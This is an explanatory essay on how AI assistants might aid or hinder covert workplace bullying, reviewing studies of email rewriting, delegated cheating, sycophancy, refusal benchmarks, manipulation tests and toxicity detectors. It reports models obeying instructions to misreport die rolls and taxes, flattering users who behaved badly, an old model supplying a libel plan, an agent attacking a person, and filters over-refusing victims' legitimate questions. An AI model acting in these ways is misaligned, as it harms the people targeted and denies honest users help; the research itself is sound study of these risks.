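Daniel could have done everything he did to Ines between March and May without an AI assistant. But an assistant might have made it easier for him to keep going, made him feel less guilty or convinced him that he was in the right. Researchers have studied something close to each of these effects, though no one in their experiments set out to harm a colleague.

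### The effort of sounding reasonable

Being harsh and professional in the same email takes some skill. In *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs*, Nguyen, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied difficult office emails using a game in which players act as a human resources officer at an invented company. In one scenario, players must refuse a new employee's request for a private office without dampening his enthusiasm for the job. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, played the recipients and decided whether each email had worked. The researchers compared more than 600 emails by people and models, and used another model to rate them for empathy and formality.

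The cold emails people wrote were usually also casual, with a curt, dismissive or openly annoyed tone. Very few were both cold and formal. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that players may have lacked the skill to be uncompromising and professional at once. Rational-appearing aggression requires roughly that combination. Poor writing may therefore protect some targets, because a colleague who tries and fails to sound reasonable will leave evidence of hostility.

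People passed 23.5% of their attempts at the game, while the two best models passed 48% and 54%. Models sometimes did even better when they rewrote a person's email. In the private office scenario, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku each passed about 40% of the time when writing alone and almost every time when rewriting, apparently because many players had the right message but the wrong tone.

These scores come from GPT-4o, and human readers might have judged the emails differently. The models also wrote longer emails, although GPT-4o still mostly rated them higher after the researchers allowed for length. The study did not measure how much time anyone saved.

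If the results carry over to real offices, an assistant should make the most difference to people whose temper or clumsy writing used to give them away. A fluent writer like Daniel would mainly save time. Saving time could still matter, because mobbing depends on repetition, and someone who has to stay courteous in writing for months may tire and send an angry email. In Lazear's model of competition for a promotion, rivals sabotage each other more when sabotage is easier.

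No study appears to have tested this prediction. A fall in complaints about rude emails, along with a rise in complaints about long runs of polite ones, would support it. Targets who are too worn out to write a complaint alone can use the same help.

An assistant can't give Daniel the access or standing he needs to harm Ines. He could leave her off an invitation because he was organising the meeting, and he could criticise her judgement because someone had asked him for a peer review. Their manager takes his opinion seriously because he works with her, and would probably ignore the same criticism from a stranger.

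The assistant also lacks local knowledge. Fortune reported in April 2026 on a study led by Esade Business School in Barcelona, in which models asked about a workplace issue tended to recommend whatever was closest to current buzzwords rather than what best suited the situation. An assistant that knows nothing about Ines will probably produce criticism that could apply to any analyst, and Daniel will struggle to support it if an investigator asks for examples. Insiders are therefore best placed to misuse an assistant, because they already have the access, standing and knowledge, and may need help only with the writing.

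### Handing the dishonest part to a machine

People often pass up a chance to cheat because they don't want to think of themselves as dishonest. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, argue that giving a task to a machine can make cheating feel less bad, especially if the person never has to tell it exactly what to do.

In the first study, 597 Americans each saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point reported, whatever the die had shown. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so honest reporting earned 35 cents and reporting all sixes earned 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others had to instruct a simple program to do it. In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to use the program. About half did, and their results were very similar to those in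 the first study.

| Way of reporting | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| Rules | Stated which number the machine should report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Examples | Chose one of three sets of past reports to train the machine | About 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

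The largest change came from the dial, which let participants ask for more money without mentioning lies. The method exaggerates the contrast a little because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so anyone who moved it a single notch from accuracy counted as a partial cheat. But the result held when the researchers changed the labels. The examples, which were less vague than the dial, also produced far more cheating than the rules did.

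Köbis and colleagues separately tested written instructions, which is how people use assistants. They asked 390 participants to write instructions for the die task, some for a human agent and some for a machine. By the participants' own description, about 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, which is close to the figure for explicit rules and far below the figure for the dial. They found no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked other people to.

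In a further study with a more realistic task, participants earned money and then declared it for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. Here they asked for slightly more cheating from machines, telling them on average to declare 82.9% of the income and human agents 85.0%.

Human and machine agents differed much more in how they responded to dishonest instructions. Across the two tasks, human agents followed only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. The machine agents (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) followed about 95% in the die task and 60% in the tax task. Adding an explicit ban on false reports to the end of the user's message reduced the machines' compliance the most. All four models are now old, and current assistants may refuse more often or less often.

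### From dice to colleagues

Köbis and colleagues' explanation for cheating doesn't depend on money, so it may also apply to hurting a colleague, although that is very different from cheating for a few cents. Just as a hint gives Daniel deniability with other people, a vague instruction to an assistant could make it easier for him to deny responsibility to himself. If he asked for candid feedback on Ines and the assistant wrote a harsher paragraph than he would have, he could send it and feel that the harshness was not really his.

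The machine in the die-rolling experiment also reported the numbers directly, whereas an assistant usually shows Daniel a draft. He has to read the paragraph about Ines and decide to send it under his own name, which makes it harder for him to feel uninvolved. An agent that sends messages without showing them to him would be closer to the experiment.

An assistant's effect on Daniel also depends on what was stopping him from hurting Ines. Köbis and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks had no social component. The participants' victims were a research budget and, in the tax task, a charity, while Daniel sees Ines every day. An assistant might weaken any guilt he would normally feel about hurting her. But if he wants her gone and feels no guilt, only the risk of being caught holds him back. An assistant could increase that risk, since Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine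 may leave more evidence than delegating to a person.

Other research suggests that whether delegation makes people behave worse depends on the task. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites an experiment in which people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine as when dealing with a person. In the paper's own study, however, people who let artificial agents act for them behaved more generously in a game about avoiding a shared loss.

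The difference between human and machine agents may carry over more easily than the participants' own behaviour. Suppose Daniel writes badly and needs help with the peer review. An assistant lets him get that help without anyone else knowing. Otherwise he would have to ask a colleague, who might refuse, tell him he was being unfair or warn Ines. The assistant removes this informal check on people who need help, but changes little for those who always wrote their own emails.

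### Approval from an assistant

Some people who hurt a colleague believe they are the injured party. An assistant that agrees with them could strengthen that belief. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) study sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or approve of what they did, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

They began by measuring how often 11 models approved of a user's actions. The models responded to 3,027 general requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 6,560 statements describing harmful acts such as lying or forging a signature. They chose only Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. In one post, described by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins. The top answer on Reddit said visitors were supposed to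 take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

The study's best-known result is that models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did, which is best read as a gap of 49 percentage points. On the general requests, people approved in 39% of cases and the models in about 87%, a gap of 48 points. The models approved of 51% of the Reddit posts, where the human figure was zero by design, and 47% of the harmful acts. The average of 48, 51 and 47 is about 49.

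For the general requests and the harmful acts, these rates exclude answers that neither approved nor disapproved. A typical model gave a clear verdict on only 885 of the 3,027 requests and 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful acts. It therefore approved of very roughly one in ten of all the harmful acts, which is still worrying but much less than 47%.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants to see how approval affects people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma where most people would consider them at fault, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, they spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their past with a model that did one or the other. Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how right they thought they were and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change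 their behaviour.

| Experiment | Participants | Change in feeling "in the right" | Change in willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, warm or neutral wording | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined dilemma, reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The changes are differences between people who received approval and people who received disapproval. They were smallest for real conflicts, which are the closest to Daniel's situation, although a one-point difference on a seven-point scale is still large for one conversation. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute, and 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

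Neither a warmer tone nor a label identifying the reply as AI significantly changed these judgements. Approval had a stronger effect on participants who considered its source objective, and many described the agreeable model as fair or honest. Participants also rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again, which gives companies a reason to keep it agreeable.

### What the comparison leaves open

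The experiments had no neutral condition, so part of the difference may come from the disapproving replies making people more willing to apologise, not from the approving ones. Cheng and colleagues explain that participants often took supposedly neutral answers as approval.

In one study from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,099 people discussed a conflict with either a sycophantic assistant or a neutral one. After a single conversation, those with the sycophantic assistant did not blame the other person more, and they were no worse at seeing that person's side. Some of the same researchers worked on both papers, so the different results do not reflect a dispute between rival groups. One possible explanation is that assistants can help people see their own faults by challenging them, but that removing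 flattery alone achieves little.

The published debate concerned a different comparison, between models and people. In a letter to Science, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Shaoshuai Meng accepted that approval had changed participants' intentions but raised questions about method. *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026) quotes the main objection, that popular Reddit comments may not reflect how people respond in real life, where they flatter too. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues agreed that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use the same assistant as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They had chosen strangers with no stake in the dispute, and their findings held when they used paid online workers instead. They left open whether friends would have responded more like the models.

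A flattering assistant changes little for Daniel if he would otherwise have complained about Ines to a friend who always takes his side. But if he would have asked a sensible colleague, he loses the chance to hear that he is being unfair.

### Weeks of agreement

Most people who use an assistant for advice come back to it. In a three-week study of 1,364 Americans, Ibrahim and colleagues had some participants discuss personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant over 12 sessions, while others had no assistant. By the end, people with the sycophantic assistant were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to close friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral assistant (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7).

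These effects are small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation. Participants did not spend less time with other people, and the sycophantic assistant did not significantly affect their intellectual humility. In another of the studies, people who had just talked to the sycophantic assistant expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them. When 500 people tried all three kinds of assistant, 54.6% preferred the sycophantic one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them.

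The studies concerned close relationships, so their results may not apply to colleagues, whom people often didn't choose to be close to. If they do apply, the most likely harm is that people stop checking their grievances with others. *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a further risk, "norm leakage", in which people who get used to giving orders to a compliant machine may start treating other people the same way. This is still a hypothesis, supported so far by signs of short-term effects. In Stanford (2026), Cheng also worries that people will lose the skills they need for difficult social situations.

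None of this research measured aggression. Someone who feels less inclined to apologise may just avoid the other person, which is much less serious than sabotaging their appraisal. Sycophancy probably matters most in an ordinary quarrel that one honest objection might have ended, and least when an aggressor has already made up his mind. The dispute at Fujifilm began with one rude exchange, and the tribunal thought AI had given an employee false confidence in his emails.

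### A vendor's test of workplace advice

The company Cloverleaf tested five AI models on workplace conflicts in *The Relational Risk Inside Your AI Rollout* (2026). Each model received five invented conflicts three times, for a total of 75 conversations. In each conversation, the user sent three messages, the first calm and the next two increasingly frustrated. Three reviewers scored the final reply on how far it encouraged the user to think about their own part in the problem, understand the other person and repair the relationship.

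Cloverleaf reports that only three of the 638 pieces of advice in the replies encouraged the user to invest in the relationship. In the two scenarios about a difficult boss, 27 of 30 replies mentioned leaving the job as an option. Cloverleaf sells an AI coach meant to improve relationships at work, so it benefits from showing that general assistants do this badly. It also wrote the scenarios and chose what to count.

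Cloverleaf's count is very strict. Cloverleaf did not count advice to ask a colleague what they had meant as investing in the relationship, because it treated this as a way to understand or manage the other person. The reviewers' own scores were less bleak, with 12% of the replies classed as genuine investment in the relationship, 36% as neutral and 52% as self-protection.

A more basic problem is that the other person in every scenario was well-meaning, but the models had no way to determine this because they received only a frustrated employee's description of a colleague or boss. Cloverleaf criticises the models for advising users to document incidents and keep their distance, but that advice would be sensible for Ines. A fair test would include some hostile colleagues and check whether the models gave different advice about them.

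In Cloverleaf's results, replies scored 16.5 out of 25 when the user was a manager complaining about people in their team, 13.8 when the complaint was about a peer, and 10.2 when it was about the user's own boss. Models apparently challenged users more when the users had authority, which is reassuring if the aggressor is a manager looking for support. But each figure comes from a single scenario, and the scenarios differed in more than power, so Cloverleaf goes too far in claiming that this "one variable" explains the gap.

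Advice also varies between and within models. The best and worst individual scores in Cloverleaf's test, 22.8 and 7.4, came from the same model in different scenarios. INSEAD Knowledge reports that when eight models were tested on a dilemma about a possibly impaired colleague in a critical job, each had its own tendencies. An investigator who wants to know whether an assistant encouraged Daniel would need his conversation with it, because asking the same question later could easily produce different advice.

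### Softer wording

Assistants may also make offices more polite. In Nguyen and colleagues' game, models that rewrote players' emails made them more formal and more empathetic, and changed the curtest ones most. When asked to make its own emails cold and casual, one model failed unless the researchers gave it examples written by people. This could prevent a quarrel when someone writes an angry email and lets an assistant tidy it.

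However, whether an assistant softens a message depends on the draft it provides. Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, studied 86 Japanese and 89 American employees who wrote to an imagined boss to ask a favour, disagree or refuse a task. Each employee wrote one email alone and two with the option of editing an AI draft, which was direct in one case and indirect and apologetic in the other.

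On average, more than 85% of the words in the finished emails came from the draft. The researchers counted markers of indirectness and deference, such as apologies and polite forms of request. Compared with emails people wrote alone, those based on the apologetic draft had 2.6 more markers per 100 words, and those based on the direct draft had 2.1 fewer. The changes were largest when a draft clashed with the norms of the writer's culture. Americans given the apologetic draft used 4.9 more markers per 100 words, and Japanese participants given the direct draft used 3.7 fewer.

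The researchers deliberately chose drafts that differed sharply, and nobody sent the emails. They also analysed only people who had asked for both drafts, which 64% of the Americans and almost all of the Japanese participants did. Still, people who accept a draft seem to accept most of its tone, so Ines shouldn't assume that Daniel is sorry if his next email to her is full of apologies.

Neither study followed a real dispute to see whether better wording led to a better outcome. There is reason to expect some benefit, because open rudeness can provoke retaliation. If an assistant removes an insult that the sender would have regretted, both the sender and the recipient are better off.

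The same change can hide hostility, because the assistant rewrites Daniel's email without changing the rest of his conduct. He can still send Ines the figures too late and copy in their manager, now with a friendly sentence about how much he values her work. Ines no longer has the curt wording that might have supported her complaint, and their manager, who sees only the friendly email, may think Ines is imagining the hostility.

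A friendly tone also becomes weaker evidence of goodwill. Suppose that, before assistants, 80% of emails from well-meaning colleagues sounded warm, as did 40% of emails from hostile ones. If Ines thought there was a 50% chance that Daniel was hostile, a warm email from him should have lowered her estimate to 33%. If everyone then uses an assistant and 95% of emails from both groups sound warm, the same email should leave her estimate at 50%.

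Models that judge emails may miss passive aggression that remains in them. In the private office scenario, a player could remind the new employee that he was already earning more than in his previous job, which Nguyen and colleagues considered tactless and passive-aggressive. The larger models marked down emails that used this argument, but the smaller ones preferred them.

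## How assistants respond to requests to harm a colleague

An assistant could also turn Daniel down. Its developer can prohibit harmful uses and train the model to refuse them, which works best when the request itself shows that something is wrong. But Daniel has no reason to tell an assistant that he wants Ines out of the department, and asking for help with a peer review is normal.

### What developers' rules prohibit

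AI companies publish rules for how their models should behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says the company wants its model, Claude, to be helpful "while avoiding actions that are unsafe, unethical, or deceptive". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's "formal framework for model behavior". AI companies also publish usage policies that tell customers what they may do with the product, and can suspend people who break them.

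Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. The policy forbids using Claude to shame, humiliate, intimidate, bully or harass individuals. It also prohibits misleading information about a person, impersonation, falsified employment records, and dossiers compiled to harass or harm someone.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "threats, intimidation, harassment, or defamation", along with deceit and manipulation. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) does not list harassment or defamation among the changes, so those bans are probably older.

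Neither policy defines bullying or harassment. The table applies their wording to the kinds of conduct covered so far.

| Use of an assistant | How the policies apply |
|---|---|
| Faking a colleague's voice or writing in their name | Both prohibit it |
| Inventing an incident for a complaint | Both prohibit it |
| Collecting private information about a colleague in order to harass them | Both prohibit it |
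| Writing a complaint that is true but leaves out facts in the colleague's favour | Possibly "misleading" under Anthropic's policy, less clear under OpenAI's |
| Writing a harsh peer review | Depends on whether the opinion is honest |
| Wording a polite email that contains a veiled insult | Depends on intent and history |
| Leaving someone off an invitation or sending them information late | Neither mentions it, so it would have to count as bullying or harassment |

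The clearest prohibitions cover lies, fakes and the misuse of private information. Daniel has used none of these against Ines, so an assistant would have to judge his conduct under the vaguer rules.

Both companies also have rules for decisions about employment. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review an AI recommendation about a worker's performance before anyone acts on it, and the worker must be told that AI was involved. OpenAI prohibits automating high-stakes actions in employment without human review. These rules protect workers from careless automation, but they wouldn't protect Ines from Daniel, because he could be the human reviewer. If he only wanted help with wording, Anthropic's exemption for internal drafting would probably apply, and nobody would have to tell her that he had used AI.

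### Tests of refusal

Researchers usually test refusals by sending models harmful requests and counting how many the models decline. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 requests to 16 models, counting versions with and without extended reasoning separately. The models declined 77% of the requests and complied at least partly with 21%, while safety filters blocked most of the rest. Another model labelled the answers, and in 95 of 100 test cases its label for whether a model had complied matched the human label.

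The requests covered 14 categories of harm, including defamation but not harassment or bullying. The table gives the refusal rates for nine of the models. These rates exclude answers that a filter blocked or the judge could not label.

| Model | Defamation requests refused | All requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92% | 88% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% | 82% |
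| GPT-5.3 | 83% | 88% |
| Grok 4.20 | 83% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42% | 77% |
| Qwen3-32B | 42% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17% | 61% |

Claude Opus 4.6 refused all 13 defamation requests when it used extended reasoning. With so few requests, one answer changes a model's refusal rate by about eight percentage points. The gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.3 could come from a single answer, but the gap between GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro is too large to attribute to chance.

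Tests like this are built from requests that already look harmful, so even a perfect score would be little evidence of how a model would respond to Daniel. Li and colleagues kept only requests that a safety classifier had labelled unsafe. One example they used to calibrate the judge is a request for a plan to harm someone's career through libel or slander, and an old model, Claude Instant 1.2, supplied one. They also removed requests to rewrite offensive text more respectfully, since these don't usually reflect harmful intent. That was reasonable for their purposes, but an employee who wants to disguise an insult could make the same request.

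### Manipulation in personal relationships

The closest test to covert aggression concerns people who manipulate a partner or someone they met online. Tan, Igarashi and Echizen (2026) wrote 110 requests for *Agentic Relationship Harm*, half in the voice of people who want to manipulate, isolate or deceive someone and half in the voice of people who want to protect themselves. One manipulator asks how to keep a person "emotionally hooked" through repeated messages, and one potential victim asks how to set limits with somebody who expects immediate replies. A good assistant should refuse the first request and help with the second, so a model can't do well by refusing everything.

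The researchers tested Llama 3.2, a small model, running on OpenClaw, the software behind the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh. GPT-4o mini judged the answers and found that the model gave harmful help to 69% of the manipulators. It also marked one answer to a victim as harmful. A general safety instruction lowered the manipulators' figure to only 60%. In some cases the model used softer language but still helped the user control the other person.

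Tan and colleagues then added a filter designed for this kind of harm, and harmful help to manipulators fell to zero. That result was almost guaranteed, because the filter replaced any answer that the judge had scored as clearly harmful, and the same judge scored the filtered answers. A second judge, GPT-5.4, also found no harmful answers after filtering, which is more reassuring.

The second judge's other results are harder to interpret because the row that reports them may be mislabeled. The paper says this judge found harmful help in 36.4% of answers to the 55 manipulators, about half the first judge's rate. But another figure in the same row, 48.2%, would equal 26.5 manipulators, which is impossible. The percentages do match whole numbers out of all 110 requests. If the row covers all requests, the two judges nearly agreed about the unfiltered model, since the first judge's overall rate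 was 35.5%.

Three people also labelled a sample of 60 answers. The researchers measured the labellers' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| What the annotators judged | Average agreement between pairs | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model refused | 98% | 0.90 |
| Whether it gave protective advice | 80% | 0.59 |
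| Whether it gave harmful help | 81% | 0.49 |

People could easily tell whether the model had refused, but they often disagreed about whether its help was harmful. A benchmark that counts only refusals avoids this problem by measuring something simpler. Tan and colleagues say people disagreed partly because an answer can look like ordinary relationship advice and still help someone manipulate another person. The same would be true of much advice about colleagues.

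These results come from one small model, so they can't show how leading assistants would behave. The requests also reveal more about the user's intent than most office requests do. Even when the researchers did not specify which users were manipulators, the filter blocked 38 of the 55 answers to manipulators and only one answer to a victim. If Daniel asked for help with a peer review, his request would contain far fewer clues to his intent.

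### When a damaging statement may be true

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He et al., 2026) includes 30 borderline defamation scenarios, a few of them about work. In one, a user wants an employment reference to mention that a former manager lost their job for theft. Two others are a compliance memo about a salesperson suspected of bribing hospital purchasers and a Glassdoor review of a previous employer's toxic culture. The reference could be an accurate warning or a lie that ruins someone's career, and an assistant may not be able to tell which.

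The benchmark tests guardrails, programs that check conversations between users and chatbots. A guardrail receives a conversation and a safety policy and has to list every rule the chatbot broke. The results below cover all ten of the benchmark's subjects, including fraud and privacy.

| Type of policy | Average number of rules | GPT-5.5 listed exactly the right rules | Claude Opus 4.7 listed exactly the right rules |
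|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 16 | 54.0% | 58.1% |
| Rules with exceptions and conditions | 29 | 35.3% | 30.4% |
| Rules based on invented concepts | 33 | 12.9% | 13.7% |

This standard is strict because one mistake made the whole answer wrong, and the chatbot broke five to seven rules in an average conversation. But exceptions matter in employment references too. An employer might allow a reference to mention a dismissal for theft if a formal investigation had confirmed the theft, but not if the only evidence was gossip.

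Zhang and colleagues found that models often reacted to keywords regardless of who had made a claim or whether the speaker was denying it. This could be a problem for targets of bullying. If Ines quoted Daniel's remarks while asking for advice, a guardrail might treat them as her own.

These tests measure how models handle open malice, personal relationships and disputed facts. None focuses on colleagues, so any conclusion about workplace requests is an inference.

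### Why one request reveals little about intent

Suppose Daniel asks an assistant to help him write, professionally, that a colleague needs to develop her judgement. A fair reviewer could send exactly the same request. If *p* is the share of requests of this kind that are malicious, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a particular request, *R*, is malicious:

P(malicious | *R*) = *p* × P(*R* | malicious) / [*p* × P(*R* | malicious) + (1 − *p*) × P(*R* | honest)]

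When honest and malicious users are equally likely to send the request, the two conditional probabilities cancel and the answer is *p*. The request's wording then provides no evidence about intent, however capable the model is.

If 2% of these requests were malicious, refusing them all would turn away 49 honest users for each malicious one. The 2% is invented, but any low rate poses the same problem. At 1% the figure would be 99, and at 5% it would be 19.

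Refusing everyone would be justified only if stopping one malicious user prevented more harm than failing 49 honest ones caused. A refusal prevents harm only if the user gives up. If half of the malicious users wrote the review themselves after being refused, each refusal would prevent half as much harm on average, so a malicious review would have to do more than 98 times as much harm as failing an honest user.

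Over-refusal means refusing a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. Li and colleagues cite earlier research showing that models trained for safety often do this. Tan and colleagues' filter, for example, blocked an answer to a victim who had asked whether it was manipulative for a chat partner to say that nobody else understood them. The assistant's explanation of the manipulation triggered the filter. If Ines asked why one of Daniel's emails felt insulting, a useful answer would also have to describe the insult.

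A filter can make few mistakes and still block more honest users than malicious ones. If this filter blocked 38 in 55 malicious requests and one in 55 honest ones, and 2% of requests were malicious, it would block about 138 malicious requests and 178 honest ones out of every 10,000 requests. The real number of honest requests blocked might be lower, because many honest users would ask less sensitive questions than the victims in the benchmark. Neither judge found any harmful help in answers to 30 ordinary questions about relationships.

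### What else an assistant might know

An assistant can do better if it has information that is more common among malicious users than among honest ones. The strength of such evidence is the likelihood ratio, P(evidence | malicious) / P(evidence | honest). Starting from the invented rate of 2%, refusing everyone who showed the evidence would have these effects:

| Likelihood ratio | Chance that the user is malicious | Honest users refused for each malicious one |
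|---|---|---|
| 1 (no information) | 2% | 49 |
| 5 | 9% | 10 |
| 50 | 51% | 1 |
| 500 | 91% | 0.1 |

A stated purpose can be strong evidence. If Daniel said he wanted Ines gone whatever the quality of her work, an assistant would have good reason to stop helping with the review. But if only one malicious user in ten admitted this, refusing those users would lower the share of malicious users among the rest only from 2% to about 1.8%. People can also invent a respectable purpose, and an honest person who has endured months of hostility might write in anger that she wants a colleague fired.

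A conversation's history may provide stronger evidence of malice than a single request. Suppose Daniel asks for help with five critical messages about Ines, and each request is twice as likely to come from a malicious user as from an honest one. If the requests were independent evidence, the combined likelihood ratio would be 2⁵, or 32, and the chance of malice would rise from 2% to about 40%.

The requests probably wouldn't be independent, though. A manager might have good reason to write five critical messages about an employee's poor work, and Ines might need help with five messages about Daniel. The number of requests is therefore weaker evidence than how they change. If Daniel kept concluding that Ines has poor judgement but changed his reasons whenever one turned out to be wrong, he would look less like an honest reviewer.

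Tan and colleagues found that the unfiltered model gave harmful help in 30% of 20 longer conversations with manipulators, compared with 69% of the single requests. The conversation history may have made the users' intentions clearer, but the scenarios also differed, so this comparison can't show why the rate was lower.

An agent with access to files can check some claims. Suppose Daniel asks it to write that Ines is unreliable because her report was late, but his mailbox shows that he sent her the figures only that evening. The agent could mention this and omit the accusation from the draft without deciding whether he was being malicious or had forgotten. His mailbox would still be an incomplete record of her work.

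An agent with access to files also puts Ines at risk, because Daniel could ask it to search for everything that makes her look bad. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* prohibits using agents to monitor people's online activities without notice or consent. A designer could limit the agent to the documents needed to check a specific claim and prevent it from searching for new accusations. That would protect Ines better than giving the agent a whole mailbox and relying on it to judge Daniel's motives.

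### Responses other than refusal

Li and colleagues found that 70% of refusals gave an ethical reason, while 23% gave no substantive reason. Most models called the user's request or intention wrong in more than half of their refusals. Apologies appeared in over 90% of refusals by OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024, but had almost disappeared by early 2026.

That tone may suit a request for help with violence, but it would insult an honest employee who wanted help describing a colleague's mistakes. About 55% of refusals offered another kind of help, and 39% provided some. The study did not measure how useful that help was.

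An assistant asked to criticise a colleague has at least four options besides writing whatever the user wants or refusing:

| Response | Possible benefit | Possible drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for dated facts | Makes the criticism easier to check | Can make a selective complaint more convincing |
| Separate observations from insinuations | Removes unsupported claims about character or motive | The user can put them back |
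| Give the colleague's likely view | May clear up a misunderstanding | May invent excuses for an aggressor |
| Suggest a direct conversation | May settle a minor dispute early | May expose a target to more hostility |

An assistant that asks for dated facts doesn't need to know who is honest. It can ask Daniel which decisions Ines got wrong and leave the criticism out of the draft if he has no examples. A fair reviewer should be able to answer, and the answers will make the review more useful to Ines.

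But a complaint can mislead even if everything in it is true. If Daniel mentioned only the occasions when Ines was short with junior staff, the assistant would help him make a one-sided complaint more persuasive. It could ask whether those occasions were typical, though he might lie. Human resources would still have specific incidents to check.

Separating observations from insinuations would help both Daniel's readers and Ines. A witness can confirm "She interrupted Tom twice on Tuesday," but "people are starting to worry about her" suggests a problem and leaves out who is worried and why. In Ines's own complaint, the same separation would keep readers from mistaking a guess about Daniel's motives for fact.

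The assistant's guess about the colleague's view is more speculative, because it has heard only one side. It might suggest that Daniel sent the figures late because he was busy, which is plausible but could be wrong. Ines could settle the question by asking him directly if they were on good terms. But if he is trying to drive her out, that conversation could give him a chance to deny everything and accuse her of being oversensitive.

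There is some evidence that people prefer these responses to a plain refusal. Li and colleagues cite one study in which users found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than answers that explained or redirected, and another in which users preferred safe general information to a direct, unexplained refusal. Neither finding shows that redirecting a hostile user protects anyone.

The closest evidence on behaviour comes from Cheng and colleagues' experiments on sycophancy, in which participants were more willing to apologise after an assistant disapproved of their actions than after it approved. That might be good in Daniel's case, but it could be bad in Ines's, because she might apologise for objecting to the way he treats her. None of these studies tested the four responses on people complaining about a colleague.

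The main objection to all four is that they can patronise real victims. Someone who has spent months collecting evidence may not want a machine to ask whether she has considered her colleague's feelings. If an assistant makes her answer a series of questions before helping, she may also feel disbelieved or, if she is exhausted, give up.

An assistant can avoid some of this by doing the work first. It could turn Ines's notes into a dated account, mark any guesses about motive and ask only for missing details. It could mention talking to Daniel as an option, without making further help depend on it or assuming it would be safe. It could likewise draft Daniel's peer review from examples he can provide and tell him which criticisms are unsupported.

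## What message-by-message detectors catch and miss

If an assistant helps Daniel write his peer review, his employer might still hope that software will flag it. Message-level detectors judge each message by its own words, sometimes together with the message before it. Most of these tools come from online comment moderation, where the main problem is open abuse.

### From labels to alarms

The best-known toxicity classifier is Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017 and will close on 31 December 2026. At its peak, it handled 500 million requests a day. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the service in *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026).

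Like other text classifiers, Perspective learned from labelled examples, in its case online comments that people had marked as toxic or not. It gives each text a score between 0 and 1, and the threshold determines which scores trigger an alarm. The scores in this example are invented.

| Message | Score | Alarm at 0.7 | Alarm at 0.5 | Alarm at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You're useless and everyone knows it." | 0.90 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
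| "That was a damn good report." | 0.55 | No | Yes | Yes |
| "This is poor work." | 0.35 | No | No | Yes |
| "Good to see you getting to grips with the basics." | 0.03 | No | No | No |

As the employer lowers the threshold, the detector starts to flag friendly swearing, then blunt criticism. To catch Daniel's remark about the basics, the employer would have to set the threshold so low that the detector flagged almost every email.

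Precision is the share of a detector's alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of harmful messages it finds. Lowering the threshold for an alarm usually raises recall and reduces precision. Researchers often combine the two into a single score, F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

Jigsaw calibrated Perspective scores on a collection in which half the comments were toxic, a far higher share than in an ordinary office, so a score of 0.6 doesn't mean that 60% of office messages with that score are toxic. Researchers also use different thresholds. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, treated scores of 0.5 or more as unsafe, while others have used 0.7.

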